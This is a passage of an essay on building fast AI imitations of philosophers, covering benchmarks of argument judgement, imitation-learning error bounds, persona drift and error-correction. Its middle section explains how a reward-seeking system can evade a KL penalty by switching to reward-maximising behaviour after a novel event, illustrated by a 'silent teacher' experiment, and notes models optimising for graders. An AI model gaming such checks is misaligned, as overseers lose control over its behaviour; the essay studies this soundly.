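In an amplified system, imitations have to assess one another's arguments as well as write their own. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. Its dataset contains 560 texts that take a position on a topic in philosophy, decision theory or the risks of advanced AI, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated the arguments on a detailed rubric, and the test compares a model's ratings with theirs. Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the arguments. The test therefore largely measures how well a model predicts Cooper's judgement of philosophical arguments, although it wasn't designed to test imitation.

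According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so even an ideal judge would reach only about 85. The score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests make up 20% each. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had an index score of 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would need 56 on the argument ratings to reach that total, so its correlation with the experts must be at least about 0.56. That is far better than chance, but Cooper and colleagues say it is well below what is possible, and they loosely expect models to approach the limit of the argument test in about a year.

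A high correlation would not show that a model had learned to think like Cooper. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a model that rated every argument one point too high would score just as well. Careful philosophers also agree about many bad arguments, so a model could score well by learning only the judgments they share. A copy of a particular philosopher also has to reproduce her disagreements with her colleagues. The test hides those disagreements where several experts rated the same argument, because it averages their ratings.

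The rest of the index measures skills other than resemblance. One test checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. A perfect imitation of a real person would probably fail some of these checks. The other test has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it deals with near-copies of itself. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% correctly. That is encouraging for a tree of imitations, whose members would constantly face such situations. But these questions have right answers, and the score excludes 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory.

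### Predicting which research plan an expert prefers

Models do much worse at predicting which research plans experts will favour. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, and a model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

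Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen label 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most models did no better than guessing and Fable 5 did only slightly better. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked near the top on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

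Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. In such cases models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions, which the human researchers had also received, warned against judging by that. Swapping the order in which the proposals were presented moved models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

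When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, only some models improved. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked. An imitation of a philosopher could take similar shortcuts. If the philosopher usually rejects arguments that depend on far-fetched cases, the imitation might reject all of them. It would match her most of the time but be wrong about the rare far-fetched case that she found convincing, which may be the one that changes her mind.

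The test is limited as evidence about philosophy because the proposals describe experiments, and judging them means guessing which experiments will work. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web, so neither side gave a considered opinion. The researchers could also discuss the proposals with each other. Doing so, and dropping the judgements they weren't confident in, raised their agreement from 53% to 68% before *TASTE* selected the clearest pairs. Models that could argue with each other first might do better.

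A larger test, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reveals a different weakness in current models, a persistent bias toward optimism. It compared models' opinions of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference, with the scores that peer reviewers had given for soundness. In the voting tree, a copy with this bias would approve weak arguments and send them upward, and the philosopher at the top would have less reason to doubt them.

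### From predicting text to earning reward

GPT-3 was purely a predictor of text when Schwitzgebel and colleagues began to train it on Dennett's writing. Today's leading models also begin as predictors of text, most of it by people, but their developers then train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that human or AI graders rate highly or that pass an automatic check. After that, a model's output depends partly on what a writer would probably have said next and partly on what earned reward. The Dennett model was therefore closer to the kind of model the proposal describes, though it was far less capable than the models of 2026.

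The second stage can pull a model a long way from human habits, as DeepSeek's mixture of English and Chinese showed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Asked to answer as Dennett, a model like that might give the answer that a grader would consider a good imitation. That answer would probably list his best-known doctrines in tidy order and miss what Dennett actually wrote, which was that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby.

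In the discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, one commenter asked why a model wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, by learning from the philosophical literature and then from human ratings. Dai was unsure, and worried among other things that developers would optimise AI for persuasion and that people would have no defence against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Another commenter distinguished between lacking training data because good examples are hard to find and lacking it because people can't tell which examples are good. Imitation avoids the second problem because the examples only have to be the philosopher's own, but reinforcement learning brings it back because somebody has to decide which answers to reward.

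A builder could therefore take a model that has had only the first stage of training and fine-tune it on one philosopher. This would give a purer imitation, but the model would probably reason less well than fully trained ones. A tempting compromise is to add reinforcement learning and penalise the model whenever it departs from the imitation.

### How the penalty works, and how a system gets around it

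Developers already use such a penalty. It compares the trained system's probabilities for each action with those of the original predictor, usually through a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If π(a) is the probability that the trained system takes action a, and β(a) is the predictor's probability for the same action, then

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible actions. Suppose the predictor thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a philosopher would end a debate by appealing to her own authority. A system that always does so incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9 units (called nats, because they use natural logarithms). If the predictor gives the action no chance at all, the penalty is infinite.

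The predictor only approximates the philosopher. Its training ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to the things she does, but not that it gives a negligible probability to everything she would never do, because in an unfamiliar situation it has too little evidence to rule things out. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on this penalty that the trained system and the philosopher can both be close to the predictor while being infinitely far from each other. For example, even if she never appeals to her own authority, a system that does so 1% of the time could stay well within its limit.

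Their main theorem describes how a capable system would exploit this. Imagine an ideal predictor that considers every computable account of the philosopher and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each account, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and from then on predicts whatever behaviour gets the most reward. Until the event occurs, the philosopher's behaviour fits both accounts equally well. The second account gets less weight only because its description is longer, since it has to specify the event and the reward. If it is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original account's weight.

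A reward-seeking system can wait for the event and then behave like the twin. The switch incurs a penalty of around 14 nats in this example, but afterward the predictor assigns the twin substantial probability, so the system can continue with hardly any further penalty. The limit on the penalty covers the system's whole lifetime, so one switch within that limit is enough. The theorem applies regardless of the philosopher's character, since the system can follow the twin even if she would never behave that way.

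More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event still to come gets more complex, but its complexity rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An imitation philosopher would be worse placed than a car because people want it for new questions, and these can involve new events that take only a few words to describe, such as the first election with duplicate voters.

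### An experiment with a silent teacher

The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, so the paper adds an experiment with Mixtral, a real language model. The trained system played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A third model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, which is stricter than the usual practice of penalising KL divergence at a constant rate. When they tried a constant rate, the teacher either found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty or learned nothing.

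The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early in the conversation to establish the silence, and maintaining it took little more of the budget. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that, according to the predictor, occurs once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore their students even that often. The system therefore stayed within the allowed distance from the predictor but exceeded that distance from real people. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained predictor above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Longer conversations did not reduce the problem, because the extra time came after the teacher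 had switched to silence.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The teacher settled on silence because silence was simple and earned fairly high reward, while the theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they maximise reward. A grader of philosophy could easily create a similar incentive. If graders like answers that concede a point before reaching a firm conclusion, an imitation could do this on every unfamiliar question, and the predictor could not rule out that the philosopher would have done the same.

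Readers of Cohen, Hutter and colleagues disagreed about how far a system should be free to depart from human behaviour. One argued that if people can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards extend further, since we could reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would have taken. This reply is stronger for malaria, where everyone can see whether the patients recover, than for philosophy, where we usually judge a conclusion about duplicates by the steps that led to it. And if an imitation took steps that the philosopher it imitates would not take, we could no longer use it to learn what she would have concluded. A third reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, which might have caught the silent teacher, because a summary of the whole text would have to look normal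 as well as each word.

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the predictor with the cautious imitator from the 2021 work, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. Any system that stays within a given distance of the imitator therefore stays within the same distance of the person. They describe this as changing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and no leading language model uses it. Developers could approximate it by training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them gives each action, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

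### How near is any present system?

In 2026 a builder could make a better Dennett model than the one from 2022. Newer models write better and assess arguments fairly well, and the old model's simplest failures, such as announcing a book that had been out for nearly twenty years, should be easy to fix. But the amplification loop requires much more. Nine of the Dennett model's 40 answers were so unlike him that no expert picked them. If the 781 copies in the voting tree failed at the same rate, about 175 would send answers that an expert would hardly recognise as the philosopher's. A much lower rate might be tolerable, but builders would need to know that the failures aren't all biased in the same direction, and the optimism of current models is a reason to suspect that they are.

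Reinforcement learning has changed the most capable systems the most. Anyone who builds on them has to accept that they are no longer imitators, or rely on a penalty to keep them close to imitation, which gives little protection on new questions. True imitation requires starting from a plain predictor and giving up some ability. No one has shown that either kind of system would follow a philosopher through a change of mind, and it is also unclear whether small errors would build up if it reasoned for the equivalent of years.

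An assistant to a living philosopher seems feasible now. It could draft the objections she would probably raise, or guess her verdict on a new case, and she could correct it within minutes. Her corrections would also be better training data than her books, because they would show her responding to cases she had not written about. The assistant would save her some time but would not replace her judgement, and the arrangement would last only as long as she was available. Dennett, for example, died in 2024, so no one can ask him about the cases his books leave open.

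## Would a faster imitation drift from its original?

An imitation that runs a hundred times faster than the philosopher it copies can do ten years of thinking in about five weeks. If it then rejects a view she has held all her life, she can't tell us whether ten years of thinking would have led her to reject it too, because she has had only five weeks.

An imitation has drifted if its conclusions differ from those the original philosopher would have reached after the same ten years of thought, given the same arguments. Nobody ever observes what she would have concluded, because even if she lives through the ten years, she will spend them reading other books, talking to other people and working on other questions.

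There may also be no single conclusion to compare a copy's conclusion with. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* doubts that one person's values always settle into a unique equilibrium, and guesses that the outcome depends on the person's environment. Perhaps the philosopher would come to favour a shared vote for duplicates in seven out of ten versions of her next decade, and reject it in the other three. A copy that rejects it might then be perfectly faithful. If 95 out of 100 copies rejected it, they would have drifted as a group, but nobody could tell, because nobody knows how often she would reject it herself.

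### Dai's three-part model

Dai's argument that a copy might drift starts from the fact that philosophy has no visible end point. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a theoretical machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer, but an observer never knows whether another edit is coming. People who had one such machine, and no other way to solve important problems, would want to find out how it works and build more. If they couldn't, Dai thinks they should protect it, which for philosophy means giving human thinkers safety and time. They could also train a model on the machine's visible behaviour, but the machine's internal state may be impossible to observe.

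To show what a model could miss, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A philosopher proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- She evaluates the ideas and arguments that she and others have already proposed.
- This work changes a hidden state, which affects both what she proposes next and how she evaluates it.

The hidden state includes anything about her that affects her next thought but isn't visible to readers, such as how much she still trusts her intuitions about strange cases. After a year of work on duplicates, she may not be convinced by an argument about personal identity that she would once have accepted, and she may not be able to say what changed.

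Evaluation is probably the easiest part to learn. Philosophers evaluate arguments constantly, in reviews, replies and seminars, and builders can pay them to evaluate more. Builders could then train a model to evaluate arguments as the philosopher does, and have a computer search for the arguments that the model rates highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but sees no way to be confident that discarding the other two parts would be harmless, especially in the long run. The search would find arguments the philosopher would never have thought of, and the model would keep judging them as she did when its training ended, even though her own judgment might have changed since.

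Proposing ideas is harder to learn because there are few examples. A philosopher might evaluate thousands of arguments in her career but have only a handful of ideas that change the direction of her work. The hidden state is also hard to learn. With enough text, a model can infer some of it from its effects on her writing, but the model can't learn about a change that has not yet affected her writing.

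### Two philosophers with the same record

Two hypothetical philosophers, Ruth and Clara, have identical writings and recorded conversations. Both believe that every person should have one vote. Both have considered five counterexamples, found them troubling, and kept the principle. Ruth would give it up after ten counterexamples and Clara after a hundred, though neither knows this about herself.

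Training on Ruth's record produces the same model as training on Clara's. More computing power or a better training method wouldn't help, because the record doesn't show how they differ. Whatever the model does at the tenth counterexample will be wrong for one of them. If it has learned from other philosophers that people usually give up a principle after about twenty counterexamples, it may do the same and be wrong for both.

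Suppose each year of thought brings one new counterexample. Ruth will reach her tenth in five years. A copy running a hundred times faster will reach it in 18 days and the hundredth in just under a year. For most of that year, the copy will be in the range where Ruth and Clara disagree, and all its work on voting will depend on a guess.

A copy running at human speed would have to make the same guess, but it would reach the tenth counterexample at about the same time as Ruth. Its builders could then see that she had given up the principle and correct the copy. A fast copy would have done centuries of further thinking before Ruth gave them that evidence.

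A richer record might help. If Ruth had abandoned other principles, builders could check how many counterexamples it took for her to give up each one. They could also ask her to imagine five more counterexamples and predict her own reaction, though people are often wrong about that. The brain measurements that Wyeth wants to add to the training data might show her commitment weakening before her writing did, but only if it had begun to weaken while someone was measuring. Real philosophers are less simple than Ruth and Clara, but all of them have limits they have not yet reached, and an imitation that ran fast for a long time would probably pass many of those limits.

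### How errors add up

A copy can also drift when its record is adequate, because it will have learned some things slightly wrong. In the theory of imitation learning, a mistake is any step the demonstrator would not have taken in the same position, even if it is good philosophy.

Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step while the copy is in the kinds of situations its original gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no further effects, the copy would make eT of them on average. But a reasoner builds on its own earlier steps. After one mistake, the copy's notes contain something the philosopher would not have written, so the copy faces a situation unlike those in its training. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the next spoils T − 1, and so on, for an expected total of roughly

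e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ eT²/2.

The classical bound is twice this, or eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the growth with the square of T is real and not a weakness of the proof. They cite an example in which a program continues a sequence by looking at its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

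T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

This formula applies to a copy that keeps a note of whether duplicates share a vote and has a small chance of reversing the answer each time it rewrites the note. After one reversal, every later note is wrong until another reversal restores the original answer.

Errors grow much more slowly if the builders can consult the demonstrator during training. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the copy works alone for a while, and the demonstrator then says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The builders add her answers to the training data, retrain the copy, and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* To apply it to philosophy, a philosopher would have to read the copy's notes and write down her own next thought at various points. This would teach the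 copy how she would recover from its mistakes, which it could not learn from her books because she never made those mistakes.

With consultation, the bound becomes ueT, where e is the error rate in the situations the copy itself gets into, and u is the most harm one mistake can do if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The table uses e = 0.001 and u = 1.

| Steps (T) | Plain imitation, worst-case bound (eT²) | Example of the reversed note | Bound with consultation (eT) |
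|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 284 | 1 |

Over 100 steps, the worst-case bound is ten mistakes for plain imitation and one mistake in every ten runs for imitation with consultation. At 1,000 steps, the bound for plain imitation is 1,000 mistakes, or one per step, so it no longer guarantees anything. A copy running a hundred times faster takes a hundred times as many steps in a week, which raises the bound for plain imitation (eT²) ten-thousandfold and the bound with consultation (eT) a hundredfold.

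Consultation helps only if the philosopher can recover from the copy's mistakes. If the copy has misquoted a premise, she can correct it and continue, and u is small. But if it has spent months building a theory on a definition she would have rejected, she may have to discard nearly everything that followed, so u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) shows that access to the expert gives no improvement in the worst case.

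### When length stops mattering

The classical argument treats e as fixed while T grows, but a longer recording also gives the copy more to learn from. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that under certain conditions this extra information lets plain imitation do as well as imitation with consultation.

Their result concerns a common method of training, which language models also use. At each recorded step, the model receives a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what the expert actually did. Adding these penalties over a recording measures how well the model predicts the entire run. With n recorded runs and N candidate models, the trained copy satisfies

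D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n,

except with probability δ. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the copy's distribution over complete runs and the expert's, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap. The number of steps does not appear in the bound.

If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, errors do not compound as they did before. A run counts as a failure if the copy and the expert disagree anywhere in it. Until they first disagree, the run is the same whichever of them is acting. So the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the expert acts and the copy predicts, or the copy acts and the expert looks on. A copy that predicts complete recordings well will therefore also do well by itself.

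One disagreement can still lead to mistakes at every remaining step, so the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T, but not to T². If a 100-step run has a 1% chance of containing any disagreement, the copy averages at most one mistake per run. Foster and colleagues also proved that consultation can't improve on this bound without further assumptions.

The expert must be among the candidate models, and the copy must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the run. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the error shrinks only with the square root of n. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed to keep total mistakes low then grows with the square of T again. Real people are inconsistent in this way. The survey participants changed some of their own answers after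 two weeks.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly fit the theory. Copies of a program that controls a simulated walking figure, and of another that plays an Atari game, did about as well in long runs as in short ones. Each copy had the same network design as its expert, so the expert was among the candidates. In a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, longer sequences produced more failures, apparently because they required a more complex expert. A philosopher considering an objection to a reply to an objection has to keep track of similar nesting.

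If no candidate matches the expert, errors can build up again. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) considered a case where the best candidate is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert over a whole run of T steps. Ordinary training may instead select one whose squared distance is roughly ε²T. They proved that every training method that adds up losses step by step has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it but is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, they showed that no efficient method can come close to removing the growth with T, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

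For philosophy, an even greater obstacle is that the recordings must be as long as the runs. A builder with forty years of one philosopher's work has a single forty-year recording and no thousand-year recording. For Ruth and Clara, the bound covers the first five counterexamples, where they agree, but not the sixth.

### Can a copy learn as a person learns?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a trained language model can match a person over months of learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error. During a million rounds, the program changes its own weights, the numbers that determine how its network behaves. An imitator is trained on the whole process, and then the imitator's weights are frozen. To imitate the program's further progress, the frozen imitator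 would have to predict the result of millions more weight changes, each depending on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to run the program's own learning algorithm, which he no longer considers imitation.

A language model can therefore imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. According to Byrnes, it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years creating a new field.

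One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and learn from them later. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment about a model that has never encountered linear algebra and receives several textbooks on it. Nearly every sentence connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A human student would gradually understand them, because studying changes her brain and so changes how she reads. The model would read everything with the same weights, so its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. Byrnes predicted that it would make no progress, though nobody has done the experiment. The commenter thought a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, especially with reinforcement learning.

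Another commenter argued that the limitation comes from transformers, the network design behind current language models, rather than from imitation itself. Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy a learning process. In the discussion, begun in March 2026, Byrnes also cited an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new concepts. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 make this evidence less convincing, but they show little about imitation because leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning.

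Wyeth accepts that imitation is not yet faithful enough, but expects better algorithms to imitate people over longer periods, including how those people learn. Training would aim only to make the system resemble the person. While running, the system might also update its own weights in a way it had learned from imitating her.

Byrnes and Wyeth used an example about AlphaZero to try to pin down where they disagree. In the example, researchers show a transformer how AlphaZero improved from a beginner to a chess grandmaster, freeze the transformer's weights, and ask it to continue the improvement far beyond any human player. Both said this would fail. Byrnes expects the same failure if an imitator tries to continue a person's intellectual growth. Wyeth thinks future imitators could do both, though for chess they might need to play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

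Byrnes also warned against fixing the problem by adding another kind of learning to an imitation. If a program learned *Pac-Man* from people who are always kind to the ghosts, then kept learning by trying to raise its score, it would soon stop being kind to them. Likewise, a copy of Ruth that kept learning from readers' approval might get better at winning approval while becoming less like Ruth. Wyeth replied that the plan involves no such second goal.

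Byrnes restated Wyeth's idea as a search through a large family of learning algorithms for one that behaves like Joe, and Wyeth agreed. Byrnes then asked why the plan needed anything more, since builders could run a million copies of that algorithm at a hundred times Joe's speed. Wyeth strongly favours imitation but was reluctant to rely on very long runs. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, and that it isn't clear how a faithful imitation should behave after that long, because nobody has lived a thousand years.

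If Byrnes is right, a copy of Ruth could drift from her by failing to change as she would. Ruth would grow over ten years, while her copy would spend the same amount of thought recombining ideas she already had. This seems less dangerous than a copy that adopts strange new views, but it removes much of the reason to run one for so long. The objection applies more to some changes of mind than to others. A copy could give up a principle at the tenth counterexample just by keeping count in its notes. It would have much more trouble coming to see every question about identity through a theory that nobody had thought of when its training ended.

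### Drift in long conversations

Direct evidence of drift comes from much shorter runs. Developers train chat models to play a character, usually a helpful assistant, and researchers measure how well the models stay in character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Another group was surprised to find that telling several interacting models to debate made their characters less stable. This is a bad sign for using imitation philosophers, who would spend much of their time arguing with one another.

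The same paper discusses a possible explanation. Training gives the model only a sketchy idea of who the assistant is, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its other training data. Without a human in the conversation, the assistant's character tends to settle into whatever form training reinforced most. A philosopher who has written fifteen books is a much better-defined character than an assistant. But if a question goes beyond her books, the model still has to fill the gap with other training data, and it may end up imitating a generic philosopher instead of her.

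Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift using a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how closely it is playing the assistant. They had other AI models act as users in conversations on different subjects, and tracked the studied model's position along this direction after each turn. All three models they studied, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, drifted consistently in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Llama drifted most when the discussion was about whether AI has subjective experience, and least in writing tasks. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because the simulated users asked it for particular creative voices.

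These results suggest that at least one kind of philosophical discussion, the kind about AI, makes drift more likely. Such discussions prompt a model to talk about what it is, which may explain why it leaves its character. Discussing free will or promises might not have the same effect, but imitation philosophers could hardly avoid discussing AI. For example, a copy of Ruth that considers how many votes copies should have must answer as Ruth, who is not a copy, even though the answer affects copies like itself.

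Most measures of drift compare a model with its own starting point. *SPASM* (2026), which describes a method for simulating conversations between characters, has researchers ask each character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at intervals. They convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn t is then

Drift(t) = d(v(t), v(0)),

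where v(t) is the vector for the answer at turn t, v(0) is the vector for the answer before the conversation, and d is the cosine distance, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. This makes sense for a character whose motives should remain stable during a conversation. But it would count Ruth's change of mind at the tenth counterexample as drift, and would give a perfect score to a copy that repeated its first answers and ignored every argument. A better measure would replace v(0) with what Ruth herself would say after the same amount of thought, which is exactly what nobody has.

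### Asking the original

Cohen and colleagues designed a cautious imitator that asks the person it imitates when its models of her disagree. It would handle the case of Ruth and Clara better than ordinary imitation. Suppose it is imitating Ruth and, based on her record, has two equally likely models of her. At the tenth counterexample, one model gives a 95% chance that she will abandon the principle, and the other gives a 1% chance. An ordinary imitator might average the two and abandon the principle 48% of the time. The cautious imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it abandons the principle 1% of the time, keeps it 5% of the time, and asks Ruth the other 94% of the time.

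It also doesn't need recordings that last as long as its runs, because Ruth supplies the missing information when the imitator reaches a question her record can't answer. It doesn't need restarts either, and copies whose conclusions guide real decisions would not get them.

The limit that Cohen and colleagues proved for unlikely events also applies to reaching a particular conclusion. If Ruth would almost certainly never conclude that copies have no rights, and a true model of Ruth is among those the imitator starts with, the theorem limits the chance that the imitator ever drifts to that conclusion, however long it runs. As the imitator learns, its choices also approach hers.

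Asking takes time, however, and Ruth can't be sped up. If the copy thinks s times as fast as she does, asks her at a fraction q of its steps, and waits h times as long for each answer as she would spend on a step of her own, its overall speed relative to hers is

1 / (1/s + qh).

In Cohen and colleagues' example of a simulated travel agency, the imitator asked for help at about 1.5% of all steps. At that rate, a copy that runs a hundred times faster than Ruth would get through its work 40 times as fast as she would, if she answers as quickly as she thinks. If each answer takes ten times as long, because she first has to read what the copy has been doing, the speed-up falls to about six. With those slower answers, even an infinitely fast copy would work only about seven times as fast as Ruth.

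The reading would also take longer as the run continued, because in the theorem the demonstrator's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Once the copy has done thirty years of thinking, Ruth could answer properly only if she had absorbed thirty years of arguments. If she answers from a summary, the builders learn what she thinks today. She has considered five counterexamples, and reading a summary of five more may not affect her as years of struggling with them would have. She might therefore tell the copy to keep a principle that she would have given up after the same years of thinking, which would make the copy less faithful to her.

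The copy can't avoid the delay by asking another copy, because a copy trained on the same record has the same gap. It could ask other philosophers, but they would give their own answers instead of Ruth's. The copy would eventually ask fewer questions, but Ruth might retire before then.

Running the copy in short bursts would be more practical. At a hundred times human speed, a month of thought takes about seven hours. Ruth could then spend a week reading the results, correcting them and thinking about them herself before the next burst. Overall, the copy would work only about four times as fast as she does, but she would have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

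## Does imitation preserve human error-correction?

Suppose an AI copy of a philosopher, Ruth, thinks a hundred times faster than she does and doesn't drift, so it always reaches the conclusions she would have reached after the same amount of thought. The copy also inherits her mistakes. It may not correct them a hundred times sooner, because much of what leads Ruth to correct a mistake comes from outside her own thinking.

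### What speeds up and what doesn't

Philosophers discover their mistakes in several ways, and copying affects each of them differently.

| How a mistake comes to light | What happens among fast copies |
|---|---|
| Second thoughts | Speeds up |
| Criticism from people who disagree | Speeds up if builders copy the critics too, and disappears among copies of one person |
| New generations | Disappears unless somebody keeps adding new minds |
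| News from the sciences | Stays at the pace of the experiments |
| Living with the consequences of a view | Stays at human pace |

Reconsidering an argument takes only the philosopher's own time. If Ruth accepts an argument on Monday and sees the flaw three days later, a copy of her running about 100 times as fast sees it 43 minutes after accepting the argument.

Criticism needs someone who doesn't share the mistake. Critics of logical positivism asked whether its own principle about meaning was true by definition or could be tested empirically. A thousand AI copies of one positivist could have argued for centuries and still been convinced by the same answer to this objection. If developers had also copied the critics, the dispute might have ended much sooner.

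Students who never built a career on a theory can abandon it more easily. Copies don't retire, and they have no students unless someone provides them. Operators could restart a copy of Ruth from before she took a position. But a new generation differs from the last partly because it grew up in a different world, and the restarted Ruth would still have grown up in the same world as the original copy.

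In the time it takes the copy to do ten years of thinking, scientists produce only five weeks of results. AI may speed up research in some fields, but a study of how children fare when they grow up among duplicates would still have to last until the children grew up.

Finding errors in a view by living with it can take even longer. Arguments for keeping women out of medicine and law became harder to maintain once women were practising both. A country that made duplicates wait seven years to vote would need at least seven years to find out how the rule worked. A copy of Ruth could imagine the outcome, but it would rely on what she already believes about people.

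Ruth does one year of thinking for every year of news and experience, while her copy does a hundred years of thinking in the same time. Suppose they share a mistake that only experience will expose, and this takes five years. By then, Ruth will have built five years of work on the mistake, and her copy will have built five hundred.

### How good are second thoughts?

Experiments on professional philosophers give some reason to doubt that more reflection will correct their judgements. Several used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a person can flip a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. People often judge pushing to be worse. According to the doctrine of double effect, which supports this judgement,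 using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups read moral scenarios. The order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. About 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first accepted the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first.

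Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, published three years later, describes an attempt to remove these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

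One question concerned a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar question about a nuclear accident also had these two wordings. On the first such question they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved, and 79% did when it was about deaths. Among the other academics, 43% and 83% did.

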